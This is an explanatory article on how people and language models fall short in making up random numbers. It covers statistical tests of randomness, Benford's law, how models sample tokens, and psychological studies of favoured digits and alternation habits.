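# Biases of people and language models in making up random numbers

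## What random means and how a list of numbers is tested

A random number is one picked by chance, as in a die roll or a lottery draw, so nobody can work it out from the numbers before it. People and language models (the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT) are both poor at making up numbers that look random. People repeat themselves too rarely, switch too often between alternatives and favour certain digits. Language models also have strong preferences, only some of which resemble people's. Psychologists have studied the human biases since the early 1950s, and auditors and statisticians look for them in data that may have been invented.

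Interest in language models is more recent and partly practical. Researchers use them as stand-ins for people in economic simulations, where outcomes need to vary as real ones do. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 448 problems to measure how well a model can draw from a stated distribution. The same ability matters for fraud, because data made up by a model that could imitate chance perfectly would show fewer signs of fabrication.

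Suppose a teacher asks one student to flip a coin twenty times and another to imagine the flips, and gets back these lists:

HTHHTTHTHTTHHTHTTHTH

TTHHHHHTHTTTHHTHHHHT

The first list is the invented one, with exactly ten heads and never more than two identical results in a row. The second has a run of five heads and another of four, and many readers would pick it as the fake. The University of Arizona's *Real Vs. Fake Data (For Teachers)* describes a version of this exercise with 200 flips, in which the teacher sorts the lists by looking for runs of six or more identical results. About 96.5 percent of 200-flip lists from a fair coin contain at least one such run, but people who imagine the flips tend to avoid writing one.

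### A random process and a random-looking list

The word "random" has two meanings here. Eagle's *Probability and Randomness* distinguishes a random process, whose outcomes come about by chance, from a random product, which is a disorderly series of outcomes, whatever its origin. Tossing a fair coin is a random process even if it lands heads a hundred times in a row, and a person can write a disorderly list without using a chance device.

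Any particular sequence of ten fair flips has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so ten heads in a row are exactly as likely as HTTHHHTHTT. Laplace, whom Eagle quotes, explained that they look so different because few sequences follow an easy rule and vastly more are irregular. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, two never switch between heads and tails, two switch at every step, and 504 switch four or five times. An examiner who sees ten heads has reason to be suspicious because a trick coin or a lazy student would easily produce that list, while a fair coin hardly ever does.

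A list of numbers can give reason to suspect that it isn't random, but it can't prove it. Falk and Konold (1997) point out in *Making Sense of Randomness* that no decisive test of randomness exists. An examiner can choose a feature of the list and ask how often randomly generated lists would show it to the same degree.

The usual software generator follows a fixed rule from a starting value, so its output is not random in either of Eagle's senses. The output is pseudorandom, which means it has a pattern that no efficient procedure can find. For testing data, it works as well as truly random output.

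### Uniformity and independence

The digits in a random list should be uniform and independent. Uniform means that every digit has the same one-in-ten chance of appearing, and independent means that the earlier digits give no information about the next one.

A list can have either property without the other. Repeating 0123456789 twenty times gives a list of 200 digits in which each digit appears equally often, but anyone can predict the next one. Eagle describes a test that the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed for such cases, which is to select places in the sequence by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcomes at those places, then check whether the frequencies change. In a random sequence, no such rule would help a gambler. In the repeated list, the rule "take the digit after each 6" selects only sevens.

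Eagle also gives an example of the opposite case, in which someone rolls two fair dice repeatedly and writes 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Each entry is independent of the others, but the list is almost all zeros, with a 1 about once in 36 rolls.

The standard check on uniformity is the chi-square test, one of a family of goodness-of-fit tests, which ask whether observed values could plausibly come from a stated distribution. For each digit, take the observed count O, subtract the expected count E, square the difference and divide by E. The statistic is the sum over all ten digits:

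χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For random digits, χ² averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 about one time in twenty. In a list of 200 digits, the expected count of each digit is 20. If the actual counts of the digits 0 to 9 are 12, 18, 19, 23, 20, 15, 21, 32, 22 and 18, the sevens stand out, but χ² is 12.8, which random lists exceed fairly often. A list of 400 digits with the same proportions would have double the χ², 25.6, and only about two random lists in a thousand go that high.

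Repeating 0123456789 gives a chi-square value of zero because every digit appears equally often. That is suspicious, since 200 random digits have exactly equal counts only about once in a billion tries. But the ordinary chi-square test flags only values that are too large, and it ignores the order of the digits.

Another measure, the alternation rate, tests the order of a list with two values. It is the share of steps at which the value changes. Falk and Konold compute it from runs, which are unbroken stretches of one value. If n flips contain r runs, the rate is (r − 1)/(n − 1). A fair coin averages 0.5. The invented list above changes at 14 of its 19 steps, a rate of 0.74, and the real one changes at 8, a rate of 0.42.

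For digits, the corresponding measure is the repeat rate, the share of steps at which the digit stays the same. It averages one in ten for random digits, so a list of 100 should have about ten repeats, give or take three. Having no repeats would be very odd in a list of 100 but not in a list of 25, where the chance is 0.9 to the 24th power, or about 8 percent.

These measures compare only neighbouring pairs. The sequence HHTT, repeated many times, has equal numbers of heads and tails and an alternation rate of almost exactly 0.5, but it is completely predictable. An examiner has to look at blocks of three or more to detect the pattern. Grigoriev (2024), in *Indicators of the human origin of numbers*, describes fourteen measures that researchers have used, including counts of adjacent digits such as 4 and 5, and of the points where a rising series starts to fall. His simulations of random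 lists show that many of these measures are nearly uncorrelated, so a list may look normal on one and strange on another.

A different question is how far a set of probabilities lies from the target, regardless of how much evidence there is. Total variation distance measures this. For whole numbers from 1 to N, where P(n) is the probability of n, the distance from uniform is

TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

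The value is 0 when the probabilities are even. Somebody who always answers 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10 scores 0.9, the maximum for that range. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) uses it as the main measure for language models and interprets it as the share of probability on the wrong numbers. It is 0.09 for both the digit counts above and the list of 400 digits, although the evidence against chance is much stronger for the 400 digits.

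A distance computed from a sample comes out too high on average, because chance alone makes the counts uneven. A small sample can therefore make a model look more biased than it is. A hundred perfectly random digits show a distance of about 0.12. Ansari ran the same calculation on 200,000 draws from a cryptographic random number generator and still got a distance of 0.0040.

### Sample size, power and false positives

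An alternation rate other than one half is stronger evidence against randomness in a longer list. A hundred flips contain 99 steps from one flip to the next, and a fair coin changes face at each step with probability one half, so the expected number of changes is 49.5. The standard deviation, the usual size of the chance variation around that figure, is the square root of 99 × ½ × ½, or about 5. People produce an alternation rate of roughly 0.6, which in 100 flips means 59 or 60 changes. That is about ten more than expected, or 2 standard deviations. In 400 flips the expected number is 199.5, and the standard deviation is only about 10 because it grows with the square root of the length. A rate of 0.6 then gives about 40 more changes than expected, or 4 standard deviations.

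Suppose an examiner flags every list whose number of changes is at least 2 standard deviations above or below the expected number. Some random lists will be flagged by chance, and these are false positives, or Type I errors. The examiner will also miss some invented lists, and these misses are Type II errors. The power of the test is the share of invented lists that the examiner flags. The table assumes a writer who changes face with probability 0.6 at every step.

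| Flips | Expected changes | Standard deviation | Distance of a 0.6 rate | Honest lists flagged | Invented lists flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 SD | 6% | 17% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 SD | 4% | about 50% |
| 400 | 199.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 SD | 5% | 98% |

The writer's habit is the same in every row. With twenty flips the test is close to useless, and with 400 it rarely misses.

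Even a test with high power can flag mostly honest lists if fabrication is rare. For example, if ten of 1,000 lists of 100 flips are invented, the examiner catches about five of the ten and also flags about 44 honest lists. Running more tests on each list makes this worse. With fourteen independent tests, each of which flags 5 percent of honest lists, an honest list has about an even chance of failing at least one.

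A stricter threshold makes false rejections rarer. Abaskohi and colleagues compare 100 answers from a model with 10,000 draws from the true distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the two samples. They reject the model's answers only if the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, is below 0.0001. At that threshold, a model that sampled correctly would almost never fail, but the test has less power, so a model with a mild distortion may well pass.

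Grigoriev advises comparing the suspect list with many simulated random lists that have the same length and permitted values. This avoids relying on textbook formulas that hold only for long lists.

### Benford's law

Uniform digits are the wrong expectation for the first digit of many real quantities. Under Benford's law the probability that a number begins with digit d is

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

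This gives 30.1 percent for 1 and 4.6 percent for 9. Town populations and share prices often come close to it.

Berger and Hill (2019), in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, explain that a collection of numbers obeys Benford's law exactly when the fractional parts of their base-10 logarithms are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Powers of 2, factorials and the Fibonacci numbers satisfy this condition in the long run, but the whole numbers and the primes do not. The normal, exponential and uniform distributions do not fit the law exactly, though the log-normal can come as close as one likes if it is spread widely enough.

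In practice, the data should cover several powers of ten fairly smoothly. Adult heights in metres don't, so nearly all of them begin with 1 even when the data are genuine.

Berger and Hill also state a theorem that if the first digits of a quantity have the same distribution in every unit, such as metres or feet, that distribution must be Benford's. Numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1 don't meet this condition. One ninth of them have 1 as their first digit, but doubling every number raises that share to five ninths.

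The pattern fades quickly after the first digit. Berger and Hill's general formula gives the probability of any string of leading digits, and adding the probabilities of all strings with the same digit in a given position gives that digit's frequency there. The second digit is 0 in 12.0 percent of cases and 9 in 8.5 percent. For the third digit, the frequencies range from 10.2 to 9.8 percent, and by the fourth, the most and least common digits differ by less than 0.05 percentage points. This is one reason examiners of suspect data often expect terminal digits, the last ones recorded, to be close to uniform when the numbers are long enough. However, honest people round their measurements, which also makes terminal digits less uniform.

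### How a language model draws a number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short number is often a single token. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Ansari therefore computes the probability of an answer such as 17 by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of answering 1 could also include longer answers that begin with 1, such as 17.

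The draw also depends on a setting called temperature. The software in effect raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.69, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.98, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.55. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as training made them, which is why Abaskohi and colleagues chose it for their tests. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before the draw.

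The draw is a random process in Eagle's terms (strictly, a pseudorandom one), however unequal the probabilities are. If a user sends the same question a thousand times as separate requests with no shared context, the answers are independent draws from one distribution, but that distribution can be far from uniform. In batch generation, where the model writes many numbers in one response, each number depends on the ones before it, so the order can be non-random as well.

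A model's token probabilities depend on how developers trained it. They first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. To get a number from a base model, Ansari gives it two example requests with their answers, then a third request with the answer left blank. Developers then train the base model further to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that chat assistants run on. This further training changes the token probabilities, so comparing the two versions of a model can show which number preferences it had before the tuning.

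## How people make up random sequences

In the standard experiment, psychologists ask people to call out digits or write down imaginary coin flips as randomly as they can, then compare the lists with what chance would produce. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach claimed in 1949 that people can't do this well even when they try. *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 experiments, and almost all supported Reichenbach. In the one exception, by Ross in 1955, participants stamped Xs and Os on cards. Switching stamps took more effort than using the same one again, and Wagenaar suspected that this had cancelled out their habit of alternating.

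### The main habits

When people make up coin flips, they switch between heads and tails too often. Falk and Konold list seven studies in which people made up two-valued sequences of 10 to 300 symbols, with average alternation rates from 0.56 to 0.61. In *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017) found a rate of about 0.6 when 118 people typed 200 made-up flips each.

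People also make their runs too short. A fair coin gives HHHH and HHHT equally often on average, but these 118 people wrote three identical flips and then a switch about twice as often as four identical flips. Someone who switched with probability 0.6 regardless of the run's length would write HHHH two-thirds as often as HHHT. The observed ratio is closer to one half, so people seem to become more likely to switch as a run gets longer.

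In *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, Angelike and Musch (2025) analysed lists from 830 people, who each clicked 200 digits from 1 to 9 on a telephone-style keypad, one every 1.5 seconds. On average, people avoided repeating a digit straight away. They also cycled, moving on too quickly to digits they hadn't used for a while. They took 16 clicks on average to use all nine digits, compared with 25.5 after Angelike and Musch shuffled each person's digits into a random order. People also avoided the digit they had used three places earlier, and a measure of that habit alone distinguished the original lists from the shuffled ones 99 percent of the time.

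People also tend to step to a nearby number, such as from 8 to 9, as several of the experiments in Wagenaar's review found. In *A task-general model of human randomization* (Yousif, McDougle and Rutledge, 2022), 171 participants each typed 250 digits on a keyboard and tended to jump between the low digits (1 to 4) and the high ones (6 to 9). This looks like the opposite habit, though the two findings are partly compatible because the 7 is next to the 4 on a keypad.

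Wagenaar's main complaint was that nobody could combine the results of the 15 experiments. The experiments had between 2 and 124 participants, who chose among 2 to 26 symbols and produced between 20 and 2,520 of them, at a rate of one every 0.25 to 4 seconds. Some participants spoke their answers and others wrote them down, so only some could look back at their earlier answers. No two experiments differed in just one of these respects, so when one researcher found that people became less random at higher speeds and another found the opposite, nobody could tell why.

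In a second experiment, Yousif and colleagues asked people to click random places on a line. Participants still avoided repeats, but they no longer jumped between the two halves. In a third experiment, participants clicked inside a square and stayed near their previous position more often than chance would predict. So avoiding repeats is a strong habit with digits and coins, but it doesn't carry over to every kind of random choice.

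### Predicting a person's next digit

Angelike and Musch combined three of these habits in a formula that gives the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit i first gets a weight:

weight(i) = exp(ε·r + δ·d + β·log2 g)

A digit's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all nine digits. If ε, δ and β are all zero, every digit has a probability of one in nine.

The repetition parameter, ε, affects only the digit the person has just used, because r is 1 for that digit and 0 for every other. The average estimate of ε was −0.41, which multiplies the weight of a repeat by 0.66.

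The distance parameter, δ, sets how a digit's weight changes with d, its straight-line distance on the keypad from the last digit. δ averages −0.32, so each extra key's width of distance multiplies the weight by 0.73, which means people favour nearby keys.

The cycling parameter, β, applies to the logarithm of g, the number of places back that the person last used the digit. g is 1 for the latest digit, 2 for the one before, and so on. Because of the logarithm, a change in g from 2 to 4 has the same effect as a change from 8 to 16. With the average β of 0.77, each doubling of g multiplies the digit's weight by about 2.2.

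Suppose someone with these average values has just clicked 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 8, 3, 6, 5. Under the formula, the next click has about a 2 percent chance of being another 5 and a 4 percent chance of being 6. The digits 2 and 7, which were clicked longest ago, have about a 20 percent chance each. Most of the avoidance of 5 comes from cycling, since setting ε to zero would raise the probability of another 5 only to 3 percent.

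Angelike and Musch tested the formula by counting how often the person's next digit was the one with the highest probability. They compared the formula with the earlier model by Yousif and colleagues, which has one parameter for repeats and one for jumps between low and high digits.

| What the model uses | Next digits predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 11.1% |
| Repeats and low–high jumps | 14.1% |
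| Repeats and keypad distance | 15.9% |
| Repeats, keypad distance and cycling | 26.5% |

Knowing that a person never repeats the previous digit barely helps predict the next one, because it rules out only one of the nine digits and raises the success rate of a guess to 12.5 percent. Cycling helps much more because it depends on the whole list so far. Adding it improved the predictions for 95 percent of participants.

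Angelike and Musch tested the model on the same lists they had fitted it to, so its success rate on a new list from the same person might be a little lower. The model also leaves out people's preferences for particular digits. Its simulated lists cycled through the digits about as fast as human lists do. But a measure of how evenly a list uses the possible three-digit blocks still distinguished simulated lists from human ones 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

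### Judging randomness and producing it

Someone who alternates too much may believe that random lists look like that, or may know what they look like but be unable to produce one. Wagenaar therefore recommended asking people to pick the truly random list from a set, so that they don't have to produce one. Baddeley said in 1966 that his participants could do this, but he published no data. In three other early studies, including one by Wagenaar, people instead chose lists with too many alternations.

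Later studies mostly agree with those three. In an experiment that Falk and Konold describe, 219 people rated lists of 21 symbols with alternation rates from 0.1 to 1, and on average they rated the lists at 0.6 highest. Farmer and colleagues gave both tasks to the same people and found an alternation rate of about 0.6 for each.

The bias is smaller when people can adjust the process that generates the sequence. In *The consistency of the subjective concept of randomness* (Yu, Gunn and colleagues, 2018), 46 students watched or listened to a stream of colours, shapes or tones and pressed buttons to make repeats more or less likely. They stopped at an average switching probability of 0.53, and at 0.55 for grids of coloured squares. Both averages are reliably but only slightly above one half.

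These averages suggest that people have a mistaken idea of what randomness looks like, since they make the same error when they don't have to produce anything. But the same individuals may not make it in both tasks. Falk and Konold cite one researcher who found moderate correlations between people's results on different randomness tasks and another who found low correlations or none.

### Why people alternate too much

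Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that people expect even a short stretch of coin flips to be representative of the coin, with about as many heads as tails in an irregular order. This would lead people to alternate too often between heads and tails. If a stretch of n flips has equal numbers of heads and tails, its average alternation rate is n/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.67 for four flips and 0.6 for six. A person who kept the counts equal over every six flips or so would alternate at about the rate found in the experiments.

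But the six-flip length isn't part of the theory. Falk and Konold object that the theory doesn't specify how short the stretches are or how closely they must resemble the long run, so it predicts that people will alternate too often but not how often. They consider it little more than a good description of what people do.

Farmer and colleagues also checked whether people who alternate more believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails becomes more likely after several heads. After the experiment, 27 of the 118 participants said that tails was more likely after five heads. Their alternation rates were no different from those of the other 91. This is evidence that explicit belief in the fallacy doesn't cause people to alternate more, but people may still feel that tails is more likely while knowing that it isn't. Most participants said they would bet on tails after five heads, and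 87 percent found it counterintuitive that tails was no more likely.

Other explanations involve working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once. Kareev argued in 1992 that people try to write a typical list but can only balance heads and tails over the few flips they remember. Rapoport and Budescu's 1997 model works like drawing cards from a small deck held in memory, where using up a head makes a tail more likely next time. Baddeley thought instead that people can generate only a limited amount of information per second, so they fall back on familiar patterns when rushed.

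The evidence on how memory affects people's lists is mixed. In some experiments, a second task made the lists less random, while Falk and Konold cite others in which a heavier memory load made them more random. They point out that both results could be true. A person with no memory would start afresh at every flip, and a person with perfect memory could take all the earlier flips into account, so the lack of randomness may come from remembering only a few of them.

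Memory limits can't be the whole explanation, though. People still prefer lists that alternate too much when they can look at a complete list for as long as they like, and memory limits shouldn't matter much then. Farmer and colleagues also found that people alternate less after watching real coin flips, and watching flips is unlikely to improve anyone's memory.

Falk and Konold propose that people judge how random a list is by how hard it is to encode, meaning to put into a form they can remember or copy. A list like XXXXXXXOOOOOOO is easy because "seven Xs, seven Os" describes it completely. In their experiments, 97 people rated the randomness of 21-symbol lists, and 80 others memorised the same lists. The longer a list took to memorise, the more random it seemed to the raters, with a correlation of 0.94 across the ten alternation rates. Perceived randomness correlated less strongly, at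 0.63, with entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable each symbol is from the one before. Lists with alternation rates of 0.6 and 0.7 were the hardest to memorise, although lists at 0.5 are the least predictable.

Falk and Konold divide each list of coin flips into runs, such as XXXX, and alternating stretches, such as XOXOXO. They then count the pieces, counting each alternating stretch twice because it takes more effort to track. The total correlated at 0.95 with how random people thought the lists were. The correlation is this high partly because it compares averages over many people, which hides the disagreement between individuals. The theory is mainly about how people judge lists. It could explain what people are aiming for when they make up a list, but not how they choose each flip.

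### The argument from limited experience

Hahn and Warren argued in 2009 that people's expectations are accurate given how they experience chance. A person sees a limited number of flips in a row and can keep only the last few in mind. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a window, about four flips wide, that slides along a longer list. HHHH is missing from about 53 percent of lists of 20 fair flips, but HHHT from only about 25 percent. So someone who has seen many short lists will have come across HHHT in more of them.

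This is surprising because both patterns appear 1.06 times per list on average. But HHHH can overlap with itself, while HHHT can't. A run of six heads contains HHHH three times, so its appearances are crowded into fewer lists.

The argument works only if people notice whether a pattern occurs at all and pay less attention to how often. HHHT and HHHH occur equally often on average, so average counts give no reason to expect HHHT more. In a 2010 reply to a critique by Sun, Tweney and Wang, Hahn and Warren argued that an average is misleading when a few lists contain a pattern very many times, just as a few millionaires distort the average income. Warren and colleagues repeat this defence. But even if it is right, the argument doesn't justify the gambler's fallacy, because the flips are independent.

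Farmer and colleagues tested the theory by showing everyone the same 200 random flips, split by short pauses into two blocks of 100, twenty blocks of 10 or forty blocks of 5. Afterwards, the alternation rate of people who had seen blocks of 100 fell to about 0.5, and their ratio of four-flip runs to broken runs such as HHHT rose by 0.35 to 0.77. People who had seen blocks of 5 hardly changed. They suggest that people learned nothing new from blocks of 5 because these are close to what they see in everyday life.

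The result is good evidence that experience matters and that people learn more from long unbroken stretches. It is weaker evidence for the sliding window, because people might have learned only how long runs can get, and blocks of 5 cut most of the long runs short. Farmer and colleagues also claim that their theory is better than the encoding theory at predicting which four-flip patterns people write. However, they used entropy to represent the encoding theory, and Falk and Konold had already shown that entropy was a worse predictor than Falk and Konold's own measure of difficulty.

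In a separate experiment with 72 people, Warren and colleagues fitted a model in which the only bias is a tendency to break a run after three identical flips. In the best fit, people broke such runs about 77 percent of the time before they watched random flips and about 62 percent afterwards, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin. They accept that this departs from chance but dispute that it is a failing, given the limits on what people can observe and remember.

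### Local sampling with momentum

Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) offer a newer explanation in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*. They propose that people routinely reason about uncertain quantities by calling possible values to mind one after another, and that people asked for random numbers report the values that come to mind. The sampling is local because each value tends to be close to the last, and it has momentum because the values tend to keep moving in the same direction.

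According to older theories, people produce random lists by suppressing their habits. The sampling theory instead predicts that people make the same errors whatever distribution they are sampling from, including uneven ones and ones they have only just learned. Castillo and colleagues report that two experiments confirmed this. The theory also fits the preference for nearby digits that Angelike and Musch found, and momentum would carry a person away from the digit they had just used. It is harder to apply to coin flips, which have only two values and no direction to move in.

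If the theory is right, made-up numbers can show how people think about risk. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* uses random generation to trace the outcomes people consider when they choose between gambles.

### Whether people can learn to be random

People can learn to produce more random sequences. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, Neuringer (1986) had students type sequences on a computer keyboard using two numbers. At first, every student's sequence differed significantly from a random one. The computer then gave them feedback on 5 or 10 statistical measures, and they learned to produce sequences that were indistinguishable from computer-generated random numbers on those measures. The sequences might still have failed other tests. Neuringer later reviewed research on people and animals in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People*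 and concluded that rewarding varied behaviour can bring it close to a random process.

Competition also makes people's choices more random. Budescu and Rapoport had people play a two-person game in which one player's gain was the other's loss and the best strategy was to be unpredictable. Falk and Konold report that the players' choices were closer to random than the lists of a control group given the usual instructions, whose alternation rate was 0.58. The result doesn't show whether this was because the players had a good reason to avoid patterns or because thinking about an opponent made it harder to remember their own earlier choices.

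The usual instructions may encourage people to alternate. According to Warren and colleagues, most studies ask people to imagine a fair coin and write a sequence like the ones it produces, or one that is representative of it. A participant could reasonably take this as a request for a typical list and leave out anything that looks unusual, such as a long run. In a 1958 experiment by Ross and Levy, which Wagenaar reviewed, participants alternated too much after the experimenters told them how often to expect runs of each length.

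This objection is strongest for short lists. A typical list of 200 flips alternates close to 50 percent of the time and has several long runs, so a participant who wanted to write one shouldn't alternate 60 percent of the time. The bias also appears under other instructions. Yousif and colleagues asked only for digits that were as random as possible, and people still avoided repeats. Angelike and Musch analysed lists from participants who had received an explanation of randomness, and these participants still cycled through the digits too fast.

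Falk and Konold note that a minority of participants in most studies have the opposite bias and repeat themselves too often, and that people tend to keep their own style from one list to the next. In Angelike and Musch's estimates, people vary more in their tendency to repeat digits than in their tendency to cycle through them. The cycling parameter has an average of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so if its values follow a normal distribution, about 98 percent of people cycle too fast. The repetition parameter has an average of −0.41 and a standard deviation of 1.48, so on the same assumption it would be positive for about four people in ten. Those people have no extra aversion to repeats, but most of them would still repeat digits less often than chance would, because cycling already makes repeats rare.

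## The digits and numbers people favour

Besides avoiding repeats, people who try to be random prefer some digits to others. When asked for a single digit, they choose 7 by far the most often. When they invent a long list, they don't favour 7, but they tend to use small digits slightly more often than large ones.

### Naming one number

Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka (1976) asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. They pooled the answers with those from three earlier studies and, as Ansari reports, found that 28.4 percent of the 1,770 people had chosen 7, compared with the 10 percent expected if all digits were equally popular. When 166 people chose a number from the twenties, 27.7 percent said 27.

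Kubovy and Psotka argued that people choose a number that will look spontaneous, so they reject any that seem too obvious. They suggested that 7 is the "oddest" digit because it belongs neither with 2, 4, 6 and 8 nor with 3, 6 and 9. People may also reject 0 and 1 for being at the end of the range, and 5 for being in the middle, which leaves only 7.

The writer Ian Leslie describes a version of the experiment in which the experimenter casually added "like 7" to the request, and the share of people who chose 7 fell to 16.6 percent. This is good evidence that people avoid an answer once it seems obvious, because the hint should have made 7 more popular if people chose it just because it was the easiest digit to think of. When 139 people were asked for a number in the range 70 to 79, only 15.5 percent chose 77, and Kubovy and Psotka thought the double 7 looked trite.

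The explanation of why people choose 7 in particular is weaker, and was offered only as a conjecture. 27 is a multiple of 3, so it fits the rule only if people judge the last digit and ignore the rest of the number. Leslie also reports that 7's share was only 17 percent when people chose from 6 to 15, which is still ten options. Excluding the endpoints, even numbers and multiples of 3 from that range leaves 7, 11 and 13, so people would have two alternatives to 7. But this explains the lower share only if people judge the whole number, not just the last digit as with 27.

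Another explanation is cultural, since there are seven days in a week and many people consider 7 lucky. The low share for 7 in the range from 6 to 15 counts against luck as the whole explanation, because 7 should be just as lucky there. But luck may still play a part, as that share was 17 percent, well above the 10 percent expected by chance. *Special Number or a Mere Numerical Array?* found a preference for 7 among Japanese participants and linked it to luck. IFLScience's *Is the Blue Seven Phenomenon Real?* describes similar results from 533 American schoolchildren and from studies in Kenya and Australia. Both explanations could account for such a widespread preference, and *A short note on number preference* argues for combining them.

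Small changes in wording can also change the favourites. In a 1977 study by Kubovy that Grigoriev describes, 2.2 percent of people said 1 when asked for the first digit that came to mind, but 18.0 percent did when asked for the first "one-digit number". The word "one" seems to have prompted the answer without people noticing. Openly mentioning 7 had the opposite effect, presumably because people noticed it.

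### Choosing from 1 to 100

The evidence for larger ranges comes mostly from informal surveys. In 2024 the YouTube channel Veritasium asked people for a random number between 1 and 100 and received 200,000 answers. According to Upworthy's *Pick a random number between 100. You probably chose 37*, the most common were 7, 73, 77 and 37. The least common were 90, 30, 40, 70, 80 and 60, so people avoided round numbers. Veritasium also asked which number the fewest other people would choose. The top answers were 73 and 37, almost tied, so even people trying to avoid each other's choices often made the same ones.

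Chance can't explain these differences. If people chose evenly, each number would get about 2,000 of the 200,000 answers, give or take 45. But the respondents may not be typical of people in general, because they volunteered and some may already have known of 37's reputation as the "random" number. Magicians have a trick that relies on a spectator choosing it.

The ranking also depends on which answers count. According to an automated summary of the video on TubeGraph, the list of favourites leaves out 1 and 100, because they appear in the question, and 42 and 69, because many people don't consider them random. The survey's list therefore can't show whether people avoid the endpoints of this range. Accounts also differ on the order of the remaining numbers, and *The Mystique of 37* (Bhutoria, 2026) puts 37 and 73 ahead of 7 and 77.

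Other surveys have found different favourites. The blog post *What happens if you ask people to pick a number 'at random'* (telescoper, 2018) discusses a Reddit survey of 6,750 people in which 69 was the most popular choice, followed by 77 and 7. The popularity of 69 probably reflects Reddit users' sense of humour more than how people imagine randomness.

Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group for a random number from 1 to 100 and another for their favourite number. The two sets of choices had a correlation of 0.48, so the numbers people like also tend to be the ones they call random. But the "random" numbers were larger, averaging 46.9 compared with 30.7 for the favourites. The most common random choices were 5, 67 and 69, which tied, but there were only a few answers per number on average, so this is weak evidence about which numbers are most popular.

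People choose small numbers when there is no upper limit. The Science Creative Quarterly's *Pick a Number Between Zero and Infinity* reproduces an account of a poll on an Oxford street corner, where about 150 passers-by named a random number "between zero and infinity". The most common answer was 3, given by 11 people, followed by 7, 5 and 12.

### Inventing many numbers

For Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, subjects made up a series of results for a "pick 3" lottery, in which each result has three digits. The instructions told them to make the digits in all three places random. They produced 8,280 digits, or 2,760 lottery numbers. From most to least common, the digits were:

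1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8, 5

The digit 1 ranks first, although hardly anyone in Kubovy's study named it as the first digit that came to mind, and 7, the digit people most often pick when choosing only one, ranks seventh.

The subjects' choices were closest to uniform for the leftmost digit. But many subjects couldn't produce uniform digits even when they consciously tried, and success in one position was not associated with success in another. This suggests that the subjects who got one position right hadn't found a method they could apply to the whole number.

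Mosimann and colleagues also found no strong correlations between different subjects' digit choices, so a particular person's favourites may be quite different from the ranking, which is a group total. The ranking also doesn't show how large the differences in frequency were, so adjacent digits may have been almost equally common.

One likely reason 7 ranks low in long lists is that a list full of 7s wouldn't look random, whereas someone who names only one number can choose the digit that seems most random. People also tend to cycle through the digits, which evens out the totals. The remaining differences between digits may come from weaker habits that a single choice doesn't reveal.

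People seem to prefer small numbers when they make up random sequences. *Not all numbers are equal* (Towse, Loetscher and Brugger, 2014) reanalysed data from 134 adults who had produced random sequences of the numbers 1 to 10. On average, 51.3% of the numbers they chose were from the lower half of the range, and 1, 2 and 3 were especially popular. Two of the same researchers had earlier analysed 16 experiments with the numbers 1 to 6. Small numbers were more common in all 16, but the average surplus was less than one number in a list of 66.

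Children had the opposite preference. Towse and colleagues also examined sequences by 225 children, most aged 8 to 11. In lists of 70 or 75 numbers, the children chose about two more from the upper half of the range than from the lower half. Yet they chose 1, 2 and 3 more often than 4, 5 and 6. When they could use only the numbers 1 to 7, they leaned slightly towards the lower ones, but this could be due to chance.

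Towse and colleagues suggest that 1, 2 and 3 have a special status because children learn them first. They think the adults' wider preference for small numbers may come from imagining numbers on a line, with the small ones on the left, and tending to pay more attention to the left side of space. The preference was somewhat stronger in written lists than in spoken ones, which fits this idea. But people who write can also look back at their earlier choices, so the comparison doesn't show that the explanation is right.

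### Leading digits and Benford's law

A preference for small digits might make invented numbers roughly follow Benford's law, under which low first digits are most common. Hill (1988) examined this with six-digit numbers that people made up. The first digit was 1 more often than if all digits were equally likely, and 8 or 9 much less often. The second digits were much more uniform than the first. Benford's law has the same features, so Hill concluded that people's numbers share some of its properties.

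However, the first digits of made-up numbers resemble Benford's law only loosely. *Sensitivity to statistical regularities* (Burns, 2009) gives the figures for Hill's 742 participants, who were mathematics students. Only 14.7 percent of their numbers began with 1, and the most common first digit was 6, at 15.7 percent. These first digits are closer to an even split (total variation distance 0.11) than to Benford's law (0.25).

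Burns suspects that the request for a *six*-digit number made people think of 6. In a 1948 study by Hsü, 1,044 people made up four-digit numbers, and the most common first digit was 4. Kubovy's 1977 experiments provide stronger evidence, because he varied the wording. When he asked for the first four-digit number that came to mind, 27 percent of the answers began with 4. When he asked for a number between 1000 and 9999, only 4 percent did, and 52 percent began with 1.

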